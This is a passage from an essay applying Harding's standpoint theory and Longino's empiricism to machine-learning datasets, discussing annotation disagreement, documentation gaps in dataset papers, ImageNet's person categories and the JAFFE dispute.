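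Like Harding, most standpoint theorists now accept that there are many standpoints. Wylie goes further and leaves open which features of someone's position matter to a given project, so gender might not matter. This makes the selection problem more manageable, especially if theorists state their claims narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a complete standpoint theory must specify who has the advantage, on what subjects, over whom and why. For instance, car mechanics know more than car owners about what is wrong with cars, because they repair them.

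Speakers of the dialect used in the 200 comments could claim a similar advantage in knowing how its words sound to other speakers. That advantage gives them no special authority over what a website should remove, and it doesn't settle whose reading to use when they disagree among themselves.

Deciding who is marginalised also requires a theory of who has power over whom, and people develop such theories from their own positions. One of Longino's objections was that standpoint theorists cannot decide which standpoints deserve privilege without circular reasoning.

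Harding's preference for values that advance democracy has the same difficulty. She wrote in 2015 that strong objectivity "requires direction by social justice values and interests". An opponent could ask why those values should direct research rather than, say, loyalty or piety. If Harding replies that they are just, her answer relies on the values it is meant to justify. She could instead reply that they have led to less distorted beliefs, which is a real argument, but someone would have to measure the distortion by a standard that doesn't already contain those values.

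Sometimes there is such a standard. If egalitarian researchers predict the behaviour of baboons better than their rivals do, a reader who dislikes equality can still see that the predictions came true. The objection then becomes the earlier demand for evidence. The objection is harder to answer for a label like "offensive". If a team calls its new labels less distorted because they treat speakers of the dialect fairly, it has already assumed that fairness matters. It would be odd to reject the labels for that reason alone, but the team should defend the assumption openly.

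### Longino's four conditions

Longino's own theory, critical contextual empiricism, starts from a claim that Harding borrowed from her, which is that what data support depends partly on what researchers already believe. Suppose researchers find that a hormone and a type of behaviour are correlated. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if they assume that hormones help to control such behaviour and are not merely among its effects. Scientists seldom state such assumptions. Longino argues that social values can enter science through them and that no mechanical rule will keep those values out.

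She therefore makes objectivity a matter of how a community behaves. Scientists can't inspect everything they take for granted, but colleagues who don't share an assumption may notice it. For their criticism to have any effect, the community has to meet four conditions:

- **Public forums:** there are recognised places for criticism.
- **Uptake:** members respond to criticism and sometimes change their views because of it.
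- **Shared standards:** critics can appeal to public standards, including the aims of the research, and can also criticise those standards.
- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority:** social power doesn't decide whose criticism counts, though differences in expertise may.

Nobody in such a community needs a privileged standpoint. Members can expose each other's assumptions because they don't share them, and neither has to be right more often or understand society better. A conservative could expose a progressive colleague's assumption as easily as the reverse. In a passage that Axtell quotes, Longino says that criticism makes the subjective objective "not by canonizing one subjectivity over others" but by requiring ideas to survive scrutiny from several points of view. She thus avoids the bias paradox and much of the selection problem.

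Diversity alone doesn't meet these conditions. Adding a third annotator made the panel in the example more diverse, but the panel still had no forum for criticism and no uptake of it.

Longino also recommends responding to a well-supported theory with harmful social consequences by developing a rival. For example, a person committed to equality who encounters a genetic explanation of racial differences in IQ scores has a reason to explore another explanation, such as Claude Steele's theory about anxiety over performance. If several accounts of the same thing can be correct, science gains a new one. Even if only one can be correct, scientists shouldn't accept any account until they have tested the alternatives. Högberg and colleagues use much the same logic when they propose that researchers build several ground truths for one task.

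Longino acknowledges the main weakness of her theory, which is that an assumption every member shares is safe from criticism within the community. The assumption may even grow stronger because it seems to have survived so much criticism. Her remedy is openness to criticism from outside, though the right critics may be out of reach. She calls a belief justified in a narrow sense if it has survived criticism from every perspective inside the community, and in a broad sense if it has also survived criticism from perspectives outside it. In both cases, a later critic may reopen the question.

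This brings Longino close to Harding, but Harding tells a community which outsiders to approach, while Longino mostly asks it to be open to them. A busy community that is comfortable with its consensus could be open to outsiders for years without hearing from any.

Kristen Intemann has tried to combine the two views in what she calls feminist standpoint empiricism. She found in 2010 that they had moved closer together but still disagreed about what kind of diversity helps and what role ethical and political values may play. Longino wants critics with different assumptions and values, so a group of economists with different political outlooks might do well by her test even if none of them had ever been poor. Standpoint theorists care more about differences in social position and whether people have thought critically about their own.

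The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Intemann wants empiricists to accept that better values produce better theories, and that she questions unlimited pluralism. She argues that if long inquiry has found racist and sexist values unjustified, scientists need not take theories based on them seriously. This would save a lot of wasted effort, but it is risky because a community that shares a mistake will feel just as sure that inquiry has settled the matter.

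### The value-free ideal and inductive risk

Defenders of the value-free ideal worry that such remedies will do more harm than the original problem. They don't want wishful thinking to decide which theories scientists accept, and they want results that hold for everyone, whatever their values. The philosopher Hugh Lacey separates three claims that often go together. Autonomy means that science does best without political influence. Neutrality means that theories neither presuppose nor favour particular social values. Impartiality, which matters most to defenders, means that only evidence can justify accepting a theory.

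Impartiality allows values to influence which questions researchers choose, and its defenders can agree with Harding that a motive need not spoil the research. In their view, values do damage when they determine the answer.

The distinction suggests a sensible way to handle the 200 comments. The team could publish one set of labels for each meaning of "offensive" and let users choose between them. This approach would not require a theory of standpoints. Axtell describes a similar argument for separating science from policy, which is that officials can then trust the research they receive and remain responsible for how they use it.

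In practice, it is hard to separate questions from answers. Doctors call a condition a disease partly because it is bad for people and partly because medicine might help. Anyone who asks how many people have a disease has therefore relied on a value judgment before counting anybody. A defender of the distinction can correctly reply that the value is in the question, but people who download a dataset often see only the answers.

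The argument from inductive risk goes further, because it concerns the answer itself. Evidence is rarely conclusive, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and the decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Doctors sometimes stop a clinical trial early and accept weaker evidence than usual, because the effect is dramatic and waiting would harm patients.

The mushroom labels show how this works. Let *p* be the probability that a mushroom is poisonous. Calling it edible has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a poisoning. Calling it poisonous has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of wasting a good mushroom. "Poisonous" is the cheaper label when

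*p* > cost of waste / (cost of waste + cost of poisoning)

If a poisoning is 99 times as bad as a wasted mushroom, the threshold for labeling a mushroom poisonous is a probability of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. Two botanists who agree that a mushroom has a 5% chance of being poisonous could therefore choose different labels without disagreeing about any fact. A team that decides how many votes make a comment "rude" must similarly weigh flagging harmless remarks against missing insults.

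Defenders of the ideal can answer that the botanists should report the 5% and leave the decision to the cook. Dataset builders could often do something similar by publishing every annotator's vote. This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely, because someone still has to decide whether the evidence for the 5% is good enough.

The argument gives people a reason to demand more evidence before they accept a dangerous conclusion, but a conclusion isn't less probable just because it is unwelcome. The argument also doesn't help a community notice its own values, because if everyone weighs the two mistakes in the same way, the threshold for evidence will look like common sense.

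### When disagreement helps in AI work

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, draw on both standpoint theory and Longino's tradition. They are concerned about "perspectival homogenization", which occurs when a step in building an AI system removes or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. Taking a majority vote, recruiting similar annotators, or publishing only the merged labels can all do this.

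They give four reasons to value disagreement:

- People from different backgrounds know different things, and members of mixed groups are less likely to assume that everyone already agrees.
- Some people have developed a standpoint that helps them to recognise harms others miss.
- Argument makes people look for evidence and give reasons. Groups whose members disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle.
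- Disagreement is evidence about reliability. Someone who learns that annotators were split over a certain kind of post should usually trust a model trained on those labels less.

Fazelpour and Fleisher expect disagreement to help most when a task is complex or uncertain, or requires knowledge that comes from a particular situation. They don't think every minority opinion is worth preserving, and routine tasks may gain little from disagreement. But they reject the common view that disagreement matters only for subjective tasks. Doctors who label clinical data can disagree for good reasons. An evaluator might notice a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of another dataset that an attacker could combine with it. If evaluators work alone and the team goes with the majority, it will discard her finding as an outlier.

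Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore recommend that teams ask for reasons as well as labels and let people respond to one another. This takes time and can cause friction, so teams may need to choose carefully who sees whose views. For recruitment, they suggest working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, since a person's demographic group doesn't guarantee a standpoint. They base these proposals largely on philosophy and research on groups, and do not test them on a dataset.

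Their advice on recruitment matters most when annotators share an assumption, because then there is no disagreement to record. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that agreement is more convincing when people reach it by different routes, so a team has some reason to be suspicious when similar annotators agree.

### Three predictions about datasets

The rival views lead to different expectations about how people will discover a shared assumption in a dataset.

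| View | What should be enough | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Value-free ideal | Better technique, such as larger samples, clearer instructions and careful replication | The assumption survives careful technical checks until someone challenges the categories |
| Longino's empiricism | Diverse insiders who can criticise the work and get a response | A diverse and responsive field misses the assumption until outsiders object |
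| Harding's standpoint theory | Outsiders, or researchers who start from marginalised lives | Insiders find the assumption first by ordinary methods |

The table simplifies Longino's view, since she also wants criticism from outside, but her theory relies mainly on diverse insiders. Her prediction applies only where a community meets her conditions. If a field ignores its annotators and misses an assumption they could have pointed out, that is not evidence against her prediction.

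Some people fit two rows, such as the Black women in universities whom Patricia Hill Collins describes as "outsiders within". They know an institution from the inside and can also see it as people on its margins do. If such a researcher exposes an assumption, Longino and Harding can each cite the case in support of her own view. It helps to ask whether the researcher used knowledge from outside the field or disagreed with her colleagues as any other insider might.

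Technique will probably play some part in every case, because researchers usually need measurements to answer a question once someone has raised it. To tell the views apart, one has to find out who first thought of measuring a given thing, and why. Even then, the known cases can't show how often any method succeeds, because they include only assumptions that somebody eventually noticed.

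## What dataset papers say they value

Researchers can avoid relying on known cases by reading many of a field's papers and looking for what nearly all of them take for granted. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) tried this for computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images and video.

They started with 50,694 manuscripts from conference proceedings and used the keywords to list tasks, such as recognising faces or detecting pedestrians. They then traced the datasets that researchers used for those tasks and found 487. They chose 113 of these: the 13 with more than 4,000 citations, and another 100 divided among faces, bodies and everything else in roughly the proportions of the full list. They treated the main papers on ImageNet separately, so they had 114 publications to read, dated from 1994 to 2020.

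They coded these in two ways. For the structured part, they recorded 95 variables about each dataset, such as whether its makers said who had labelled it. For the thematic part, they picked out sentences that implied something was important, such as one praising "accurate" labels, and grouped them into themes. They also treated what the papers left out as a sign of what the field does not value.

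Of the 114 papers, 97 introduced a new algorithm along with the data, and only 15 were entirely about the dataset. On average, 41% of a paper's paragraphs described the data, but most papers either described little else or barely described the data at all. Of the 63 papers whose data was labelled by people, only five gave any demographic information about the annotators, and four reported whether they were paid. By contrast, the paper on CMU-MultiPIE, a set of face images, reported that the images were taken with 15 cameras and 18 flashes.

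### Four preferences

Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that the field prefers efficiency to care, universality to context, impartiality to positionality, and work on models to work on data.

They use "care" to mean slow and considerate data collection, including consent and fair pay. One team advertised that it had labelled its images for less than $250. Another team wanted photographs taken before and after plastic surgery, found that people did not want to share them, and took them from the web instead. Only five of 100 datasets that contained people came with any mention of an ethics review. One of the five was CAFE, a collection of children's facial expressions, whose team also asked the parents for consent.

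Many teams wanted data that would work anywhere. One called its software for estimating ages "universal" because it had learned from varied internet photos. Teams often praised their data as diverse, usually meaning that the lighting, camera angles and poses varied. A team that cared more about context would build for a particular place or use, as one team did with a dataset for recognising live fish in fisheries.

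Dataset makers claimed neutrality most explicitly when they wrote about impartiality. They described benchmarks as objective and treated human judgment mainly as a source of error. The paper on PASCAL VOC, an object-recognition dataset, called its photos very "unbiased" because computer vision researchers had neither taken nor selected them. But the paper on VAIS, a collection of ship pictures, raised the concern that web images are biased because people tend to upload the attractive ones.

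This fits Harding's account rather well. Teams had different ideas about how photos get selected, so their papers discussed that kind of bias. Hardly any discussed who did the selecting and labelling, and no team described how its own social or professional position might have affected its choices. The teams seem to have assumed that their position didn't matter as long as they checked the labels carefully. Only one dataset in the sample, a set of faces called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, came with an explicit warning that biased data had led to discrimination.

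The counts most strongly support the preference for models over data. Many of the datasets were also hard to find later. Sixty-nine papers gave a web address, and 46 of the addresses still worked when Scheuerman and colleagues tried them. Only three datasets had a DOI, a permanent identifier that does not depend on one website.

Even so, they overstate this preference in places. They write that most of the papers concentrated on algorithms, but by their own count the main contribution was a dataset in 59 papers and a method in 53. They also say that papers solely about datasets typically go unpublished, which they can't show from a sample of published papers.

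### Values in highly cited papers

In a second study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) looked at machine learning more generally. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values praised in each. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they found them, and had 59 after merging near-duplicates.

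Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. But 68% of the papers did not mention any need in society the work might meet, and 98% did not mention any possible harm. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

People who invent a method predictably say it works well, so how they measure performance is more revealing. The papers consistently used the share of correct predictions, with every example counting equally. Suppose that 95 of 100 test pictures show people from one group and five show people from another. A model that gets the 95 right and the five wrong scores 95%, but it would score 50% if the two groups counted equally.

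Either figure could be appropriate, depending on the purpose. Researchers on fairness had proposed alternatives to the usual average, but Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of them in the 100 papers. Relying on the usual average is a good candidate for a shared assumption, because the choice has consequences and the word "accuracy" makes it hard to notice.

Efficiency also had a narrow meaning. Of the papers that valued it, only 15% valued needing few resources. More often, efficiency meant being able to train larger models or use more data. Birhane and colleagues argue from such patterns that the field's values help to concentrate power in large companies and elite universities. That may be right, but the percentages alone do not establish it. The argument also depends on their reading of the texts and on other research about who benefits.

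The largest update, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), covers many more papers in much less depth, searching 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Computer vision researchers emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. Researchers in interdisciplinary fields, such as human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing, were less likely than those in traditional fields to mention novelty or efficiency and more likely to mention openness. Comparing fields is useful because a value that everyone in one field takes for granted can stand out when another field doesn't share it.

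However, Jiang and colleagues used word lists, which work best when authors state a value in predictable language. Birhane and colleagues had tried simple automatic classifiers on their own data and got poor results for most values. The abstracts also stop in 2022. The dataset papers that were coded in detail date from about 2011 on average, and nobody seems to have repeated that coding on more recent work, so the counts are best read as a record of past values rather than current ones.

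### What an omission can show

Authors who do not say who labelled their pictures may not care, but they may also have run out of space, not been asked, or not known.

Conference papers have page limits. Birhane and colleagues see this as an advantage, because authors short of space have to choose what to emphasise. This is partly convincing. A paper with room to report the number of flashes could also fit a short sentence about pay.

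Page limits can't be the main reason for gaps in dataset documentation, since gaps also appear on websites, where a dataset's page can be as long as its makers like. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 71.52% of 6,758 datasets had no descriptive card, and that only 12% of the existing cards gave information about annotators. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 datasets on four public archives and found that none came with an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people it describes.

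What the publisher asks for seems to matter much more. In the same study of archives, every sampled dataset on Kaggle, OpenML and UCI came with summary statistics, and none on Hugging Face did. This is probably because the sites request or generate different information, not because people who upload data to Hugging Face have a low opinion of statistics.

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) provides stronger evidence. It examines 4,041 papers from two journals that publish descriptions of scientific data, so authors did not need to leave room for a new algorithm. It compares these with 232 papers from a NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which encourages authors to discuss limits and social concerns.

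| What the authors discussed | Data journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalise | 8.14% | 65.08% |
| Social concerns, where the data represent people | 12.35% | 58.36% |

About 97% of the journal papers described recommended uses, which the journals request in their guidelines. The comparison is rough, because the two groups work in different fields and a language model helped extract the information. Still, scientists in other fields are unlikely to care only an eighth as much as machine-learning researchers about whether their data generalise.

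Venues still differ in the documentation they require. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports that NeurIPS has gradually strengthened its documentation policies since 2021, while ICML and another large conference, ICLR, require no checklist or datasheet with dataset papers. Even when venues ask for documentation, some submissions omit it. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), a study of a checklist for language-processing conferences, found that 650 submissions, or 14.1% of those that collected new data, did not describe how they collected it.

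Some curators would have liked to do more. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One could not find out exactly what annotators earned because the information was confidential. Another pointed out that asking annotators about certain parts of their lives may be illegal in some countries. Some felt compelled to use categories they considered inadequate. Others wanted to preserve disagreement between annotators, but reviewers might take low agreement as a sign of poor data.

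Dataset builders like those interviewed could easily write a paper that Scheuerman and colleagues would code as not mentioning care or positionality. The interviewees are probably more concerned about fairness than most dataset builders, since the interviewers chose them on that basis. The interviews are also not a fully independent check, because Scheuerman helped lead both studies.

An omission is therefore better evidence of what a field rewards than of what its members believe. Birhane and colleagues similarly write that papers reveal what authors think their community values. This matters for Harding's argument because, if many curators privately object to a norm but follow it to get published, they need colleagues who will respond to the criticism, not an outsider to point out the problem. Longino calls this response uptake and makes it a condition of objectivity.

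Interviews also miss some assumptions, because people can't report those they have never noticed. One curator described these as "stuff we swim in that we don't really realize is even there".

### The readers' own outlook

Scheuerman and two colleagues, who looked for shared values in these papers, may have shared some themselves. All three were at Google when they did the study and worked on fairness in machine learning. Their backgrounds were otherwise fairly varied. One had trained in human-computer interaction, media studies and gender studies, another in computer vision, and the third in sociology.

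They divided the datasets between them, with the first author coding most. They decided not to calculate inter-annotator agreement because, they explained, coding the papers required an understanding of how people develop vision datasets, and individual decisions could be disputed. Instead, each recoded five randomly chosen datasets from the others' shares, and they met to resolve disagreements. They also used a script to look for entries that contradicted one another.

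Their reason makes sense for the themes, where discussing a difficult sentence may be more useful than scoring it. It is weaker for a question like whether a paper mentions pay, because two careful readers should nearly always agree on the answer. But they published the coded data, so anyone can check their coding.

Birhane and colleagues measured agreement on 40% of the papers, which pairs of annotators read independently. The pairs agreed 87.0% of the time on which values a sentence expressed, but a version of kappa calculated for each paper was only 0.45. The figures were higher for whether a paper mentioned a social need (0.60) or a possible harm (0.79). Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might have found a somewhat different set of values.

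A high kappa would not have ruled out a shared outlook in either team, just as it did not for the two annotators of the 200 comments. Scheuerman and colleagues accept that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently. They regard this as a strength of the study because they have stated their position openly. Haraway would presumably approve. The statement helps readers see where to look for an oversight, but someone still has to check for one.

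The names of the four displaced values depend a good deal on the outlook of the people reading the dataset papers. Two of those values, context and positionality, are prized in social computing, the field from which the study draws many of its recommendations. Nobody could list everything that a paper leaves out, so readers have to decide which omissions matter. A statistician might have complained about missing error estimates, and a lawyer about copyright. The readers' outlook also affects the choice of what to count, but it has much less effect on the counts themselves.

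This does not make the criticism wrong. Two of the three readers came largely from outside computer vision, and their different idea of what a good description of data should contain helped expose omissions that computer vision researchers had repeatedly let pass. Harding would expect this, but so would Longino, since the team included an insider and published its criticism for others to answer.

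The Google connection is harder to assess. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. Scheuerman and colleagues, who include three researchers at Google, report no similar count for datasets. It would be unfair to conclude from this omission that they didn't value the question, because they criticise the industry's treatment of crowdworkers and may have had other priorities. But they draw the same kind of conclusion about dataset creators from what the 114 papers leave out.

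Written statements can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting a concern that has no effect on the work. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) give an example from their own education. They are graduate students in AI who recorded 16 hours of conversation about their experiences and analysed the notes.

For an assignment in an introductory data science course, three students had to remove unusual patients from a set of medical records before modelling insurance risk. The instructions called these patients noise and presented the step as routine. The three students recognised themselves among the groups they were deleting. A discussion question prompted students to consider that the model might work worse for the people being dropped, but the exercise then continued with the "cleaned" data, and an automatic grader left no room to object.

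Someone coding that assignment for its values would have recorded a concern for the people affected. Raman and colleagues noticed that the concern changed nothing, but at the time they blamed their discomfort on inexperience and trusted that their professors had thought about it. Three people's recollections of a course cannot show how common such exercises are. A survey of assignments could, if it recorded whether students' answers to the ethical question could affect the model.

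## Categories of people in ImageNet and face datasets

A published list of categories is more direct evidence than an omission from a paper, because anyone can read the list and ask why its makers divided people that way. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, has 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which are kinds of people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a study by ImageNet's own team, describes how the categories of people got into the dataset.

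### A dictionary, search engines and a crowd

The ImageNet team wanted pictures for as many English nouns as possible, so it took a list of nouns from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that Princeton University developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning, such as "car" and "auto", and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table is a kind of table. Each group that the team used became a category in ImageNet.

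The team then typed the names of the categories into several search engines, adding related words and translating the searches into other languages. Only about a tenth of such results were right, so the team paid crowdworkers to check them. A worker saw one category, such as "Burmese cat", with its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained one. A picture entered ImageNet once enough workers had clicked on it, and the team required more agreement for categories that were harder to see. The resulting collection had 14,197,122 pictures.

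At every step, someone outside the ImageNet team seemed to make the decision. WordNet's compilers had chosen the words, search engines supplied the pictures, and strangers confirmed them. This is neutrality in the sense of a fixed procedure, and its advantage was that no team member could easily add a favourite category. Yang and colleagues still call WordNet a "natural answer" to the question of which concepts to include. But using it this way meant assuming that whatever its words describe can be photographed.

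ImageNet's success made the choices behind it harder to see. Accuracy in its yearly contest rose from 71.8% to 97.3% before the contest ended in 2017. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bringing the People Back In* that once many researchers rely on a dataset, they tend to forget how people made it and treat it as a neutral scientific object. The magazine *Logic* traces ImageNet's power to a widespread industry belief that benchmarks measure performance objectively.

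The crowd workers also had no direct way to object to a category. Those shown pictures for "loser" could say which ones fitted, but not that a photograph can't show whether someone is a loser. Enough workers selecting no pictures would have had the same effect, but people asked whether a picture contains something tend to say yes, and the search engines had already picked out the most distinctive examples. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian". Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that someone is Bahamian, but a search returns people in traditional Bahamian costume, and a careful worker will confirm them.

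### What Crawford and Paglen showed

In September 2019 the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay about the assumptions behind image datasets. They examined ImageNet's person categories and the pictures in them, and found a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". The categories also included many racist and misogynistic slurs. "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" were separate categories, even though people of the two ranks don't look different.

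They also trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*, where anyone could upload a photograph and see how the model labelled them. The demonstration was somewhat artificial, because people normally used ImageNet to recognise objects, but it let the people in the pictures see how such a system would classify them.

The essay combines two complaints that need separate answers. One is that many of the labels are insulting. The ImageNet team had tried to prevent this in 2009 by removing every category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur". The team therefore already agreed with its later critics about slurs, but it mistakenly relied on WordNet to mark them all. Someone reading through the list of 2,832 names could have found most of the rest in a day or two. This looks like ordinary carelessness, which Harding accepts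 as part of the explanation for biased science, and the field's existing methods were good enough to correct it.

Few researchers had a reason to read the list, though. Most worked with a subset of 1,000 categories selected for the contest, and only three of those are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. (Crawford and Paglen write that the subset left out the person branch entirely, which is slightly wrong.)

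Crawford and Paglen's other complaint is that ImageNet's makers assumed a person's character or status shows in a photograph. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. This assumption is a much better candidate for one the team shared, because it does not depend on rude words. "Debtor" is a polite category, but it makes no more sense as a label for a face than "loser" does. I doubt anyone on the team would have defended the idea that debtors look alike. They only needed to assume that a noun with enough confirmed pictures is a usable category.

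### What the team measured

The team had begun its own study in the autumn of 2018. It asked 12 graduate students from four countries to mark each person category as offensive, sensitive or safe, and told them to err on the side of caution. They marked 1,593 categories, or 56%, as unsafe. These include words that are not slurs, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", which are harmless in themselves but could cause offence when a machine applies them to a stranger.

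Crowdworkers then rated the remaining 1,239 categories for "imageability", a psychological measure of how easily a word brings a picture to mind. The scale ran from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and each category's score was the average of about nine ratings. The median score was 2.60. Only 158 categories scored 4 or more, including "rock star" at 4.86 and "cashier" at 4.20, while "job candidate" scored 2.64.

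| Person categories | Number | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The team planned to delete the unsafe categories and advised researchers not to train models on the ones that are hard to picture. About 94% of the person categories were therefore unsuitable, by the team's own standards, for recognising people in images.

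These figures strongly support Crawford and Paglen's criticism, but imageability also has a weakness. Raters find a word easy to picture when they already have an image of it, and a stereotype can provide that image. The measure will therefore pass any category that most people imagine in the same way. "Bridegroom" scored a perfect 5.0, which Yang and colleagues attribute to imagery highly biased towards one culture. "Daughter" also scored 5.0, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other woman or girl. The team even included "bride" and "nurse" among 20 test words with fixed answers, which it used to discard careless raters. The rule was lenient, since a rater who answered all 20 could flatly contradict four of them and stay.

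Measuring a model's accuracy would not have exposed the problem either. The team trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories, and it did somewhat better on the easily pictured ones (63.8%) than on the others (53.0%). But it reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Searches for that word had returned ancient artefacts, and some of the pictures contained no people, so the model easily distinguished them from photographs of gymnasts. That high score shows only that the pictures in the category resemble one another.

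Repeating the original procedure, as researchers did when they rebuilt ImageNet's test images, would not have helped either, because it would also have repeated the choice of categories. Imageability ratings did expose the problem. Psychologists had used these ratings long before 2018, but nobody in the field had thought to apply them to the categories.

It is hard to say who deserves the credit for that. Paullada and colleagues write that a large part of ImageNet was removed in response to Crawford and Paglen, but the dates don't fit this very well. By Crawford and Paglen's own account, the person images went offline in January 2019, eight months before their essay came out. The ImageNet team had submitted its study for review in August, and states that it started and carried out the research alone.

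But the two groups had some contact. Crawford and Paglen had been studying datasets for two years, and they thank Olga Russakovsky, a member of the team, among the people who helped them or discussed these issues with them. The team refers to people who had reported abusive categories in WordNet. The critics therefore included outsiders and insiders, and a supporter of Longino could fairly cite the episode as a case of uptake. However, that uptake took ten years, and no ordinary check on the dataset had prompted it.

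Crawford and Paglen would not accept the team's solution. They argue that deleting offensive terms can't make a dataset neutral, and that taking the pictures offline prevents others from studying what models have already learned from them. The first point is true only in the strictest sense of neutrality, and it doesn't justify keeping the category "loser". The second seems right, and a restricted archive for researchers would have addressed it.

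### Lyons's reply

Crawford and Paglen explain their method with JAFFE, a smaller dataset of 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. They write that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions, and that its makers assumed a fixed and uniform relation between a woman's expression and what she really feels. Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, replied in two articles that this account is almost entirely wrong.

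In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) explains that the three researchers took the photographs in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how people see faces, and did not train a machine on them. They gave each volunteer a word, such as the Japanese for "anger", and the volunteers posed as they liked while watching their own reflection. Sixty Japanese women then rated how strongly each picture showed each of six expressions. The documentation includes a warning that the expressions are never pure and that a label records only the expression the volunteer was asked to pose.

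The makers also had evidence against the uniformity that Crawford and Paglen say they assumed. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) recalls that Gyoba, an experienced perceptual psychologist, warned at the start that Japanese observers would not reliably recognise fear. The warning proved correct, as "fear" received the highest rating for only 25% of the pictures in which a volunteer had posed it. The team had prepared for this by having a separate group rate the set without the fear pictures. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one of the anger poses as anger.

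Insiders found this problem early, using ordinary methods and knowledge of earlier Japanese experiments. Both the value-free ideal and Longino's account predict that outcome. Critics who studied the dataset as a cultural object missed the problem, although it was in the accompanying files.

Some of the people who later reused the pictures did make the assumption that Crawford and Paglen describe. The computer vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang proposed training a neural network on JAFFE and, according to Lyons, was eager to announce that it recognised expressions better than people do. Lyons vetoed the claim because the human raters had never seen the labels that the network learned from. JAFFE still became a popular benchmark, and by 2007 Lyons was publicly warning that classifying these pictures is a different problem from recognising emotion. Users can evidently add an assumption to a dataset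 after its makers have finished with it, by keeping the labels and ignoring the notes.

Lyons's defence is weakest on the choice of the six expressions. He answers that many psychologists use them and that their use goes back to Darwin. This is a reasonable ground for comparison with earlier work, but it also lets a community's categories pass from one study to the next without anyone having to argue for them.

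Lyons also accuses Crawford and Paglen of ignoring consent. They showed JAFFE pictures at exhibitions in Milan and Paris, although the volunteers had agreed only to non-commercial scientific use. A photograph in which one of the women was recognisable later appeared for sale on the Getty Images website. Crawford and Paglen had objected to researchers using people's pictures without asking, so their doing the same is a good example of Haraway's warning that no position is innocent.

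Lyons reports that by July 2021 *AI & Society* had retracted its version of the essay from its website, but he does not give the reason. He acknowledges that he is defending a dataset he helped to make, but the documentation and ratings support his main points. His criticism has little bearing on the essay's account of ImageNet's person categories, which the team's own figures confirm, and he describes himself as sympathetic to the essay's overall aims.

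### Gender and race in face datasets

Face datasets have far fewer categories than ImageNet, and their makers often use these categories to check whether a system works equally well for everyone. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined 92 image datasets that researchers had used or discussed in recent work on faces. In 33 of them, the makers had labelled individual pictures by gender, and in 15 of those 33 also by race.

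Most makers of the surveyed datasets gave no reason for their categories and did not say how they had assigned them. Makers cited a source for their definition of gender in only two datasets, and for their definition of race in three. The survey concludes that dataset makers present these classifications as insignificant, indisputable and apolitical.

Racial categories varied much more between datasets than gender categories did, which bears on Harding's argument. One dataset had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", and another had "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". The team behind Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M used three terms from nineteenth-century race science and said that these covered all the major races in the world. For gender, almost every team used the same two categories. The closest to an exception was a dataset in which 5% of the faces were marked "unsure".

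| Label | Datasets with the label | Makers who described how they assigned it |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Gender | 33 | 4 (12%) |

These are roughly the figures one would expect if people explain their choices mainly when they know that others choose differently. The numbers are small, and researchers may have been more careful about race for other reasons, such as fear of giving offence. But the pattern fits Harding's claim that a community examines the values its members disagree about and not the ones they share.

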